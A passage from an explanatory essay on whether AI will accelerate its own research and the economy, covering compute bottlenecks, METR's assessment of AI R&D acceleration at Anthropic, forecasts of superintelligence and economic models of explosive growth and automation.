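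This is strong evidence of diminishing returns, but diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. Over the period Bloom's team studied, the number of transistors grew about 35% a year while research effort grew about 7%, a ratio of about five, which is well above one. Chip research became much harder, but each doubling of research effort still produced about five doublings of the transistor count. If chips had done this research themselves, in proportion to their transistor count, progress would have kept accelerating.

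Thorstad has a better argument about that last condition. He points out that large increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in what people care about. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. If AI's ability to do research behaves like this, R rises much more slowly than S, and λ/β has to be much higher than one for progress to accelerate.

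The usual reply is that more efficient software also lets a company run more copies of its AI. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of workers, even if none of them is any cleverer. This is a good answer for work that can be split among many workers, such as testing a thousand variants of a training method, but a weaker one for work that needs an insight none of the copies is capable of.

### Experiments need computers

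AI researchers also need chips to find out whether their ideas work. A program can propose a hundred ways to train a model in an afternoon, but someone still has to train models to see which ways are better. If thinking and experiments contribute equally, research input is

R = √(L × C),

where L is labour, from people and AI together, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas formula. If AI multiplies the labour by 100 and the chips stay the same, research input rises only tenfold.

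This greatly weakens the feedback. With C fixed and L proportional to S, growth is proportional to S^(λ/2−β). For λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the exponent falls from 0.2 to −0.3, and each doubling now takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Progress now accelerates only if λ/β is above two, rather than above one.

The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is exactly one. With an elasticity of two, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research input about 30-fold. With an elasticity of one half, the same increase would not quite double research input, and no amount of labour could more than double it. Thinking harder can replace some experiments, for instance when a researcher spots a flaw before running a test, but nobody knows how many.

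Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four AI developers to estimate how easily research labor can substitute for compute. Their basic model gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which would make compute a minor obstacle. When they accounted for frontier experiments getting bigger as models do, the estimate fell to about zero, which would make compute an almost complete barrier. Both estimates come from the same four companies, so the answer depends mostly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

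If researchers can test ideas on small models, better software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the supply of computing power for research in effect grows as software improves. If ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers must keep testing at full scale, and the number of chips they have limits their progress. AI workers also run on chips, so a company that adds AI workers has fewer chips left for experiments unless it buys more chips.

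### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how strong the feedback already is inside one company. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, reproduces much of METR's summary and its list of what Anthropic shared, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, its training compute and headcount, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

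The main public measurement is METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The central estimate means Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

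Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also covers doubts about the index and the data. METR had expected diminishing returns and the reliance on compute to make such an acceleration difficult, and its staff still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

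METR's estimates also vary with how it analyses the benchmarks, from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). However, Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version of the analysis came out at around two, so 1.1 seems to be an outlier.

It is more worrying that Lorica gives the acceleration as only 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than they had. Catching up is easier than leading, because a company that is behind knows what is possible and can sometimes work out how competitors did it. METR also concedes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. Epoch's public index shows no comparable acceleration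 over the same year.

Rodriguez explains that Toby Ord reaches 1.4 by a different method. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such a run produces a one-time jump in ability. When he excludes that jump, the other scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised a similar possibility about Mythos Preview, citing leaked information that it belonged to a new tier of larger models. The jump might then be temporary, with later models returning to a slower pace.

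METR, which saw Anthropic's compute figures, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Ord did not see those figures. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom Rodriguez quotes, says the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Still, readers who have only the test scores can reasonably treat Ord's figure as a serious alternative.

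### How much of it did AI cause?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of all the research. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8, and without it Anthropic would still be going 1.2 times as fast as before. On this simple reading, AI is responsible for around 40% of Anthropic's current progress. If the pace has actually risen only to 1.4, the same share would mean AI added about 0.3.

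The public evidence for the 80% is thin. Rodriguez reports METR's argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. She also points out that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the starting date is weak evidence that AI was responsible. A record of which people or programs produced each improvement would be better evidence. METR saw some such data, but Anthropic didn't let it publish the details.

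Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check but defended the decision. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

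METR found more progress at Anthropic than the company had publicly claimed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. The article also reports that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies do give it access and free use of their models. The gap between the two accounts and the lack of payment are some reason to doubt that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, simply wanted an outsider to confirm its rapid progress.

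The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Rodriguez says that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, so the statement was true but not very informative. The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is reached when progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since said in its share-offering documents that it has crossed the threshold, judging partly by the models it expects to build next.

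### From a doubled pace to tenfold researchers

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.

1. A model's capability comes from training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. If they supplied half of the earlier growth, they must now improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
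2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally and uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, so the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms. That makes it four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers need still more help just to keep the new pace, and Cotra guesses that the gain is now around tenfold.

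A tenfold gain, she explains, would be like each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving every researcher a team of ten would usually achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

Cotra says that substantially more or less than tenfold is plausible. The result of the second step depends on labour's share of research input. A threefold gain in algorithms requires about a fivefold gain in labour if labour counts for two thirds of research input instead of half, and a 27-fold gain if it counts for only a third. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a less demanding estimate, that a fourfold gain would speed up AI progress 1.75 times. If the same relationship holds for larger gains, doubling the pace would take a gain of between five- and sixfold.

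In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Cotra finds it striking that this matches her own figure. But Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. For example, a programmer who finishes ten times as many features may still have to wait for chips that everyone shares.

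Counts of code are a little more objective. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Thomas Kwa of METR examined what eight times as much code implies about research as a whole (Kwa, 2026). Every economic model he tried showed a more than twofold gain if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer than necessary.

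Conversely, someone who finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers work ten times as fast should also doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Redwood Research reasoned this way before METR's assessment. It guessed, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff only about 1.55 times as productive, which would speed up progress by about a fifth under Redwood's own relationship between productivity and progress. METR's result is evidence against that guess, but the strength of that evidence depends largely on the redacted material.

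### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez describes the kind of sequence that would produce this, in which Anthropic makes two years of progress in one year, then two more years of progress in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. The first stage is already over, and the rest would take no more than 12 months in total, however many there are.

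That conclusion needs a good deal more than METR's doubling.

- AI caused most of the doubling, and will contribute more as it improves.
- Its contribution will grow faster than ideas become harder to find.
- Companies will keep adding chips for training and experiments at least as fast as before.
- No other bottleneck will appear at a higher speed.
- Progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to virtually all cognitive work.

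The second assumption is more demanding than it looks. Suppose, as in Cotra's first two steps, that algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth and that labour and experiments matter equally. Training compute doesn't speed up, so algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. Doubling the overall pace then takes a ninefold gain in labour, quadrupling it takes a 49-fold gain, and an eightfold pace takes a 225-fold gain. After the first doubling, each further one takes around five times as much labour, even before ideas get any harder to find. The staff's own reports, which may not be reliable, show labour rising twofold over a few months.

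AI labour can grow much faster than human labour, so a 225-fold gain isn't absurd. But a company would need either far more chips to run the AI or far more efficient software, and the extra labour is itself supposed to improve the software. Whether the process can sustain itself again depends on whether λ/β is high enough. Anthropic's experience so far supports a higher ratio than many critics expected. But one year of faster progress, in which AI mostly helped people rather than replacing them, can't show that the ratio will stay high.

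METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A bottleneck may also be invisible until the work around it speeds up. If people must still spend 5% of the original research time on decisions that AI can't help with, they will hardly notice this limit when everything else goes twice as fast. But even if AI did the rest instantly, research could go at most 20 times as fast.

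The obvious measure of progress is the share of research that AI can do alone. Rodriguez reports that in early 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, and that by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extends Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. However, companies automate the easiest work first, so the last tenth could take longer to automate than the first nine tenths. That last tenth matters most because the work AI can't do limits how fast research can go overall.

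The fifth assumption has the least evidence behind it. AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR says that this may exaggerate Anthropic's progress. Naam found that AI has improved much more slowly on OpenAI's internal research tasks than on benchmarks, which is a reason to take the warning seriously. METR also sees signs that scores can understate progress. Rodriguez mentions that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. An index score can therefore miss important gains, at least in a field where proofs can be checked.

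Several people who study these risks have changed their forecasts since the assessment. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. Rodriguez reports that because of the assessment, Greenblatt now thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris, who finds METR's evidence persuasive, puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three, which still leaves it more likely than not that the compounding fails or takes longer.

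## Would AI make the economy grow explosively?

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects predictions from people close to the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more. The US economy now grows about 2% a year. Standard growth theory permits the predicted rates if machines can do nearly all the work, and automating research would raise growth further. Economists who doubt the predictions mostly think people will still do enough of the work to limit growth. On present evidence, growth above 10% is unlikely by the early 2030s, but the case against it is much weaker for later decades.

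### If machines could do all the work

Economists who call growth explosive often mean that world output rises 30% or more in a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. At 30%, the economy would double every 2.6 years. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) require output to be 30% above its previous peak, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't count.

Investment can't produce such growth today because companies run short of people. A bakery that buys a second oven without hiring a second baker doesn't bake twice as much bread. In a common textbook formula, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is labour. Doubling capital without adding labour raises output by only 26%.

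If machines can do all the work, a company that buys more machines also gets more workers, and doubling the machines doubles output. Suppose each dollar of machines produces a dollars of output a year, people invest a fifth of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The economy then grows at an annual rate of

0.2a − 0.05.

Today the economy produces roughly 40 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital. At that ratio (a = 0.4), growth is only 3% a year. Full automation therefore removes the limit that labour sets on growth but doesn't by itself make growth fast. For 30% growth, a must be 1.75, so a machine must produce output worth its own price in about seven months.

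So the price of an AI worker matters. Erdil and Besiroglu started from a rough estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 chip prices, a machine able to do one person's work would cost about $15,000. In their model, growth then passes 30% a year, even without technological progress, if people invest at least 20% of output, which is less than the world already invests.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the AI worker costs $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the decline would offset the tenfold increase in a little over eight years. But the calculation leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that AI software will use chips as efficiently as the brain uses its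 cells.

Automating research strengthens the case for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure from Bloom and colleagues for the US economy, in which productivity doubles about 0.32 times for each doubling of research effort, a gain of about 25%. If machines do all the work, including research, doubling their number doubles output directly. It also doubles research effort, which eventually raises productivity by that 25%, so output ends up about 2.5 times as large. Because output grows proportionally more than the number of machines, there is more to invest per machine, and the growth rate keeps rising.

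Progress in AI software can accelerate on a fixed set of chips only if r exceeds one. A whole economy's growth can accelerate at a much lower r because people can also build more chips and factories. If r is 0.32, growth accelerates as long as doubling the machines, without any new ideas, multiplies output by more than about 1.6.

These formulas describe economies in which people do most of the work, and nobody has observed one in which machines do all of it. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* points out that every model contains simplifications, and that a harmless one may determine the result when economists apply the model far outside the conditions it was designed to explain. Erdil and Besiroglu give a similar warning about their own conclusions.

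### Has growth accelerated before?

World output grew about 0.1% a year in the 17 centuries before 1700, according to *Eureka all day long* (2025). The rate was 0.5% between 1700 and 1820, reached 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and averaged 2.8% in the twentieth. Tom Davidson relied partly on this acceleration in a 2021 report that did much to start the current debate.

Davidson's explanation resembles the one von Foerster's team gave for population growth, in which more people had more ideas, which let them feed still more people. This loop broke around 1900, as birth rates fell. AI could restore it, because people could turn extra output into AI workers as they once turned extra food into extra people. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation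 followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

The historical data are poor, especially before the nineteenth century, but growth in income per person must have sped up at some point. If it had been 2% a year for the three centuries before 1870, people in 1570 would have had about 1/380 of the income of people in 1870, far too little to live on.

This evidence also fits many centuries of slow growth followed by one large jump during the Industrial Revolution, so it doesn't establish that growth sped up continuously. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the researcher Ben Garfinkel on this dispute and accept that people can reasonably doubt both the data and how closely they match a gradual acceleration. Yakovenko's finding that population growth became hyperbolic only around 1700 also fits a break better than gradual acceleration over millennia. If coal or new institutions caused the break, history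 gives much less reason to think that more workers alone would cause another.

The twentieth century is better evidence for Davidson's explanation. Growth in world output stopped accelerating as population growth slowed, as a theory based on the number of people having ideas predicts. The theory could still be wrong about machines, whose ideas may not add to ours in the same way.

### When half the work becomes free

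The case for explosive growth depends on machines replacing nearly all labour, because work that stays scarce can hold back everything else. Suppose half of an economy's output comes from office work and half from hands-on work such as nursing and construction. Let A be the amount of office work and B the amount of hands-on work, each starting at 100. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, output is

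Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B),

which is also 100 at the start. Now AI makes office work unlimited. The term 0.5/A falls to zero, and output rises to 2B, or 200. Further improvements in AI's office work add nothing, because the economy still has only 100 units of nursing and construction.

This calculation treats the displaced office workers as idle. If they all move to hands-on work, bring their share of the equipment and do the work as well as the people already there, B rises to 200 and output to 400. Output then quadruples, compared with doubling if they stay idle.

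Suppose a share s of output becomes unlimited and the elasticity of substitution is σ. Output then rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay where they are (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I*), and by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)) if they move (Erdil and Besiroglu).

| Share of output that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
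|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2× | 1.8× | 1.5× | 2.25× |
| One half | 1.3× | 2.7× | 2× | 4× |
| Nine tenths | 2.7× | 27× | 10× | 100× |

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so with an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if no workers moved to other work. Automating 90% of the economy could raise output a hundredfold. The elasticity matters almost as much as the share, but economists have mostly measured how easily capital replaces labour, rather than how easily one task replaces another. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour, while Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 for tasks.

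Even a very large gain produces explosive growth only if it comes quickly. To keep growth at 30% a year, a doubling has to happen within 2.6 years, a fourfold gain within 5.3 years, and a hundredfold gain within about 17.5 years. Spread over thirty years, the fourfold gain would raise annual growth by only 4.7 percentage points, and only for those thirty years. Office workers can't become competent nurses in a few months, so the larger gains in the table will take longer than the smaller ones.

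*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) finds conditions under which growth stays steady even when automation is nearly complete. As machines make some goods cheap, spending shifts to whatever machines can't yet produce, an effect economists associate with William Baumol. This result holds only if people still do some of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu reply to many such objections that critics don't take seriously what it would mean for AI to substitute flexibly for people across a wide range of tasks. Their reply is logically fair, but it assumes the kind of AI whose arrival is in dispute.

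Land, energy and minerals may stay scarce however capable machines become. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who notes that even 3.5% annual growth would make the world economy about thirty times as large in a century, and that the resources we now use couldn't support this. People would have to produce very different things in very different ways. But a limit on the economy's size doesn't rule out fast growth until the economy reaches it. If resources allowed only a tenfold increase, the economy could still grow 30% a year for almost nine years.

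### What separates Jones and Tonetti's slow run from their fast one

Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, estimated how past automation affected US growth and then simulated future growth. To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far companies had automated each one over the past century. They call this measurement "heroic". They conclude that if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have made little difference, because people would still have done the other tasks slowly.

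In their slow simulation, machines improve as they have in American business generally, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at the same tasks. Growth per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the fast simulation, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

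An approximate formula from the paper explains why the two diverge. Let x be the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year at the start. Growth eventually explodes if

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

is greater than one. The 0.5% is how fast people improve at their tasks, and the 3% is the starting growth rate of total output. With σ = 0.3, the slow simulation has x = 1.7% and Φ just below one, and the fast one has x = 4% and Φ of about two.

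The slow simulation is therefore close to the boundary. Its growth rate eventually approaches 19% a year, though only after a very long transition. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3 and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would explode. A proper recalculation would change other numbers too, but the slow result depends heavily on an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

Jones and Tonetti also varied whether machines can ever do the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, growth eventually explodes even in the slow simulation. But the paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of ordinary growth which of these futures we were in.

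The measurements behind both simulations are uncertain. If ChatGPT made automation look twice as fast as it was, the lower bound on machines' advantage in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The fast simulation also starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the true rate, so its dates are not forecasts.

People who expect faster growth object, more basically, that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. For this reason, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. In the fast simulation, machines initially take over 4% of people's remaining tasks a year. At that pace, halving the number of tasks people do would take about 17 years, though automation speeds up as the simulation runs. The starting rate comes from an industry that automated its tasks one by one. An AI system that could learn most office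 jobs within months of its release would have no close precedent in the data.

I think this is the best reply to Jones and Tonetti, because it accepts their account of bottlenecks and disputes only how long they last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. But AI can remove a bottleneck only once it is able to do the work and companies then let it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of the scarce tasks are automated, which would delay most of the gains even if office work were automated quickly.

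### From Acemoglu's 0.71% to growth of 15%

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published in 2024 by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that within ten years it would be profitable to use for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average saving in labour costs at 27%. Labour made up 57% of the cost of the tasks, so the average saving in total cost was about 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.71% over the decade. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts this with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which growth reaches 18% a year.

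Acemoglu's multiplication is sound, but the savings he used came from early experiments with tools that are now several generations old. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs the same year and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. Acemoglu's own estimate was similar to his original one when the paper appeared in a journal in 2025. In *AI and growth*, the Kent Clark Center's survey of economists, he accepts that future AI could be much better, but says that companies need time to perfect applications and adopt them in complex organisations.

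The Anthropic Institute paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to compare low and high expectations for 2030. It does not assign probabilities to its scenarios.

| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
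| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The modest result is slightly higher than Acemoglu's own estimate of the effect on output. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. No assumption differs by more than a factor of about three and a half between the two scenarios, but the differences multiply, so the effect on output is twenty times as large in the extreme one.

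Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. The extreme scenario requires that share to reach 30% by 2030. It would have to double every nine or ten months for three and a half years, mostly through wider use rather than AI becoming capable of more tasks. AI's abilities have recently grown faster than this, but companies have rarely adopted a technology so quickly. I therefore think the extreme scenario is possible but well outside the likely range for 2030.

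Faster research contributes almost nothing to these results. Even in the extreme scenario, it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because experiments still depend on physical work and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their projections stop at 2030.

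### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but that economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast.

Moll and Imas advise estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years and only then working out the growth rate. Incomes that double in 15 years grow 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas expect that most people who think this way will arrive at much lower growth rates.

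The exercise is useful because few people can compound percentages in their heads, but it relies on intuitions that come from the recent past. Someone in 1700 who knew that output had been growing 0.1% a year would have expected it to rise about 10% in a century. That intuition would have been badly wrong about the twentieth century, when output rose about 16-fold. However, growth took two centuries to accelerate that much, rather than the one or two decades that AI companies' staff have in mind.

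Moll and Imas show that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth, and list what they think must be true for it to happen in practice.

- Companies automate quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
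- AI automates research, so technology also improves explosively.

The first assumption is doubtful for the reasons Acemoglu gives, and the objection to the second is another form of the bottleneck argument. People may keep paying for messy jobs that machines do badly, for goods that depend on a human relationship, or for scarce physical inputs such as land. As automated goods get cheaper, these can take up a growing share of spending.

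The disagreement over the third assumption is about what the owners of machines do with their money. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that workers who lose their wages can't buy what the machines produce. Erdil and Besiroglu say this shift of wealth from workers to owners could speed up growth, because rich people save more and their savings can pay for more machines. Who is right depends on whether the owners keep building data centres and factories, as the largest technology companies have done so far, or see too few customers to justify investing.

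Cyber incidents, a less familiar obstacle, could limit growth for the same reason scarce tasks do. Jones points out that when every part of a process is essential, damage to one part does great economic harm, as it would if someone used AI to hack the financial system.

A short burst of growth can happen without all five of the assumptions that Moll and Imas say are necessary. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% with almost no help from automated research, and Erdil and Besiroglu's model passes 30% with no technological progress at all. The fifth assumption matters much more for growth that keeps accelerating. Both kinds of growth are hard to get without the first two assumptions, and that requirement alone makes double-digit growth within a few years unlikely.

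Moll has bet $40,000 on his view against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and three other people have made similar bets, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because output is compared with its previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and under the terms only humans count as people.

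The odds favour Moll if the chance of such growth is below 20%, so he can take the bet without thinking it extremely unlikely. He would also win if growth reached 12%, even though that would refute what he and Imas have written. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a longer wager, which Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, wins if world output or energy use exceeds 130% of its previous peak by 2043. Barnett could therefore win long after MacAskill had lost.

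### Falling prices and signs of an acceleration

*The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2005), an economist's response to Ray Kurzweil's book on the singularity, describes two possible outcomes if computing keeps getting cheaper. Computers might do mostly the same things at almost no cost, and so contribute less and less to growth. Or they might take over one industry after another, and each would then improve as fast as computing does. The paper's example is communications, where technical progress jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% in the kinds that companies could digitize.

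Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how much more computing people buy when its price falls. If the price is p and the elasticity is ε, total spending is proportional to p^(1−ε). Suppose the price falls a thousandfold in twenty years. With an elasticity of 1.2, people buy about 4,000 times as much computing and spend four times as much on it. With an elasticity of 0.8, they buy about 250 times as much and spend a quarter as much. Steady growth requires an elasticity very close to one, which is why Quiggin called it a knife-edge.

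He thought at the time that the elasticity was slightly above one. He suggested it might stay there because some problems, such as weather forecasting, need exponentially more computing for steady improvements. In *Singularity draft review*, a week later, he was unconvinced that the singularity was near but would not rule out unprecedented growth. He republished the argument in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* because he considered it relevant to the debate over Moll and Imas's article. The new subtitle puts superhuman AI 20 years away, like fusion power.

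A reader of the 2005 post objected that the elasticity is a result rather than a cause, since people will buy far more computing as it gets cheaper if computers can take over practically everything. This is a good objection, because AI changes what computing can be used for. In 2005 a company could use cheaper chips to store more photographs, but not to replace a lawyer. Quiggin's figure from that time is therefore weak evidence about AI, though his method still applies.

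The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus turned similar reasoning into tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. If an acceleration driven by computers were on its way, people should be spending a growing share of their money on information goods as their prices fall, productivity growth should be speeding up, and capital's share of income should be rising towards 100%. Most of his tests came out negative, and in the positive ones the trends were so slow that any acceleration would be many decades away.

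More recent data lead to much the same conclusion. In the figures Jones and Tonetti use, capital's share of income in American business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace, it would reach 100% in about another 150 years, and some of the rise may have nothing to do with computers.

Output statistics could also miss part of an acceleration. Statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending, so a service that doubles every year but accounts for 1% of spending adds only one percentage point to growth. If people get vast amounts of nearly free AI work and spend their money on other things, their lives may improve much faster than measured output. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that even under full automation, theory alone can't establish how fast measured output would grow, because of new goods.

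Nordhaus's tests work best for an acceleration that builds over decades, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. The tests would be less useful if AI became able to do most jobs within a few years, because spending and income shares change only after companies start replacing people. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all the difference between modest and extreme growth appears after 2027.

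## Will automation displace most human work?

Explosive growth would require machines to take over nearly all the work people now do. For two centuries machines have taken over one task after another without causing permanent mass unemployment, because people moved to work that machines couldn't do. If AI could do every task, there would be no such work left. People would probably still find some work even then, but economic theory doesn't guarantee that it would pay enough to live on. Today's AI is much weaker, and data up to November 2026 show no widespread job losses, though in several countries fewer young people are starting work in the occupations most exposed to AI.

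### From farms to offices, and then where?

In 1900 about 40% of American workers were employed on farms, compared with fewer than 2% now. Machines took over most of the farm work, and the farmers' descendants found jobs in factories, offices and hospitals. People who predicted permanent unemployment often assumed that an economy needs only a fixed amount of work, an error economists call the lump of labour fallacy.

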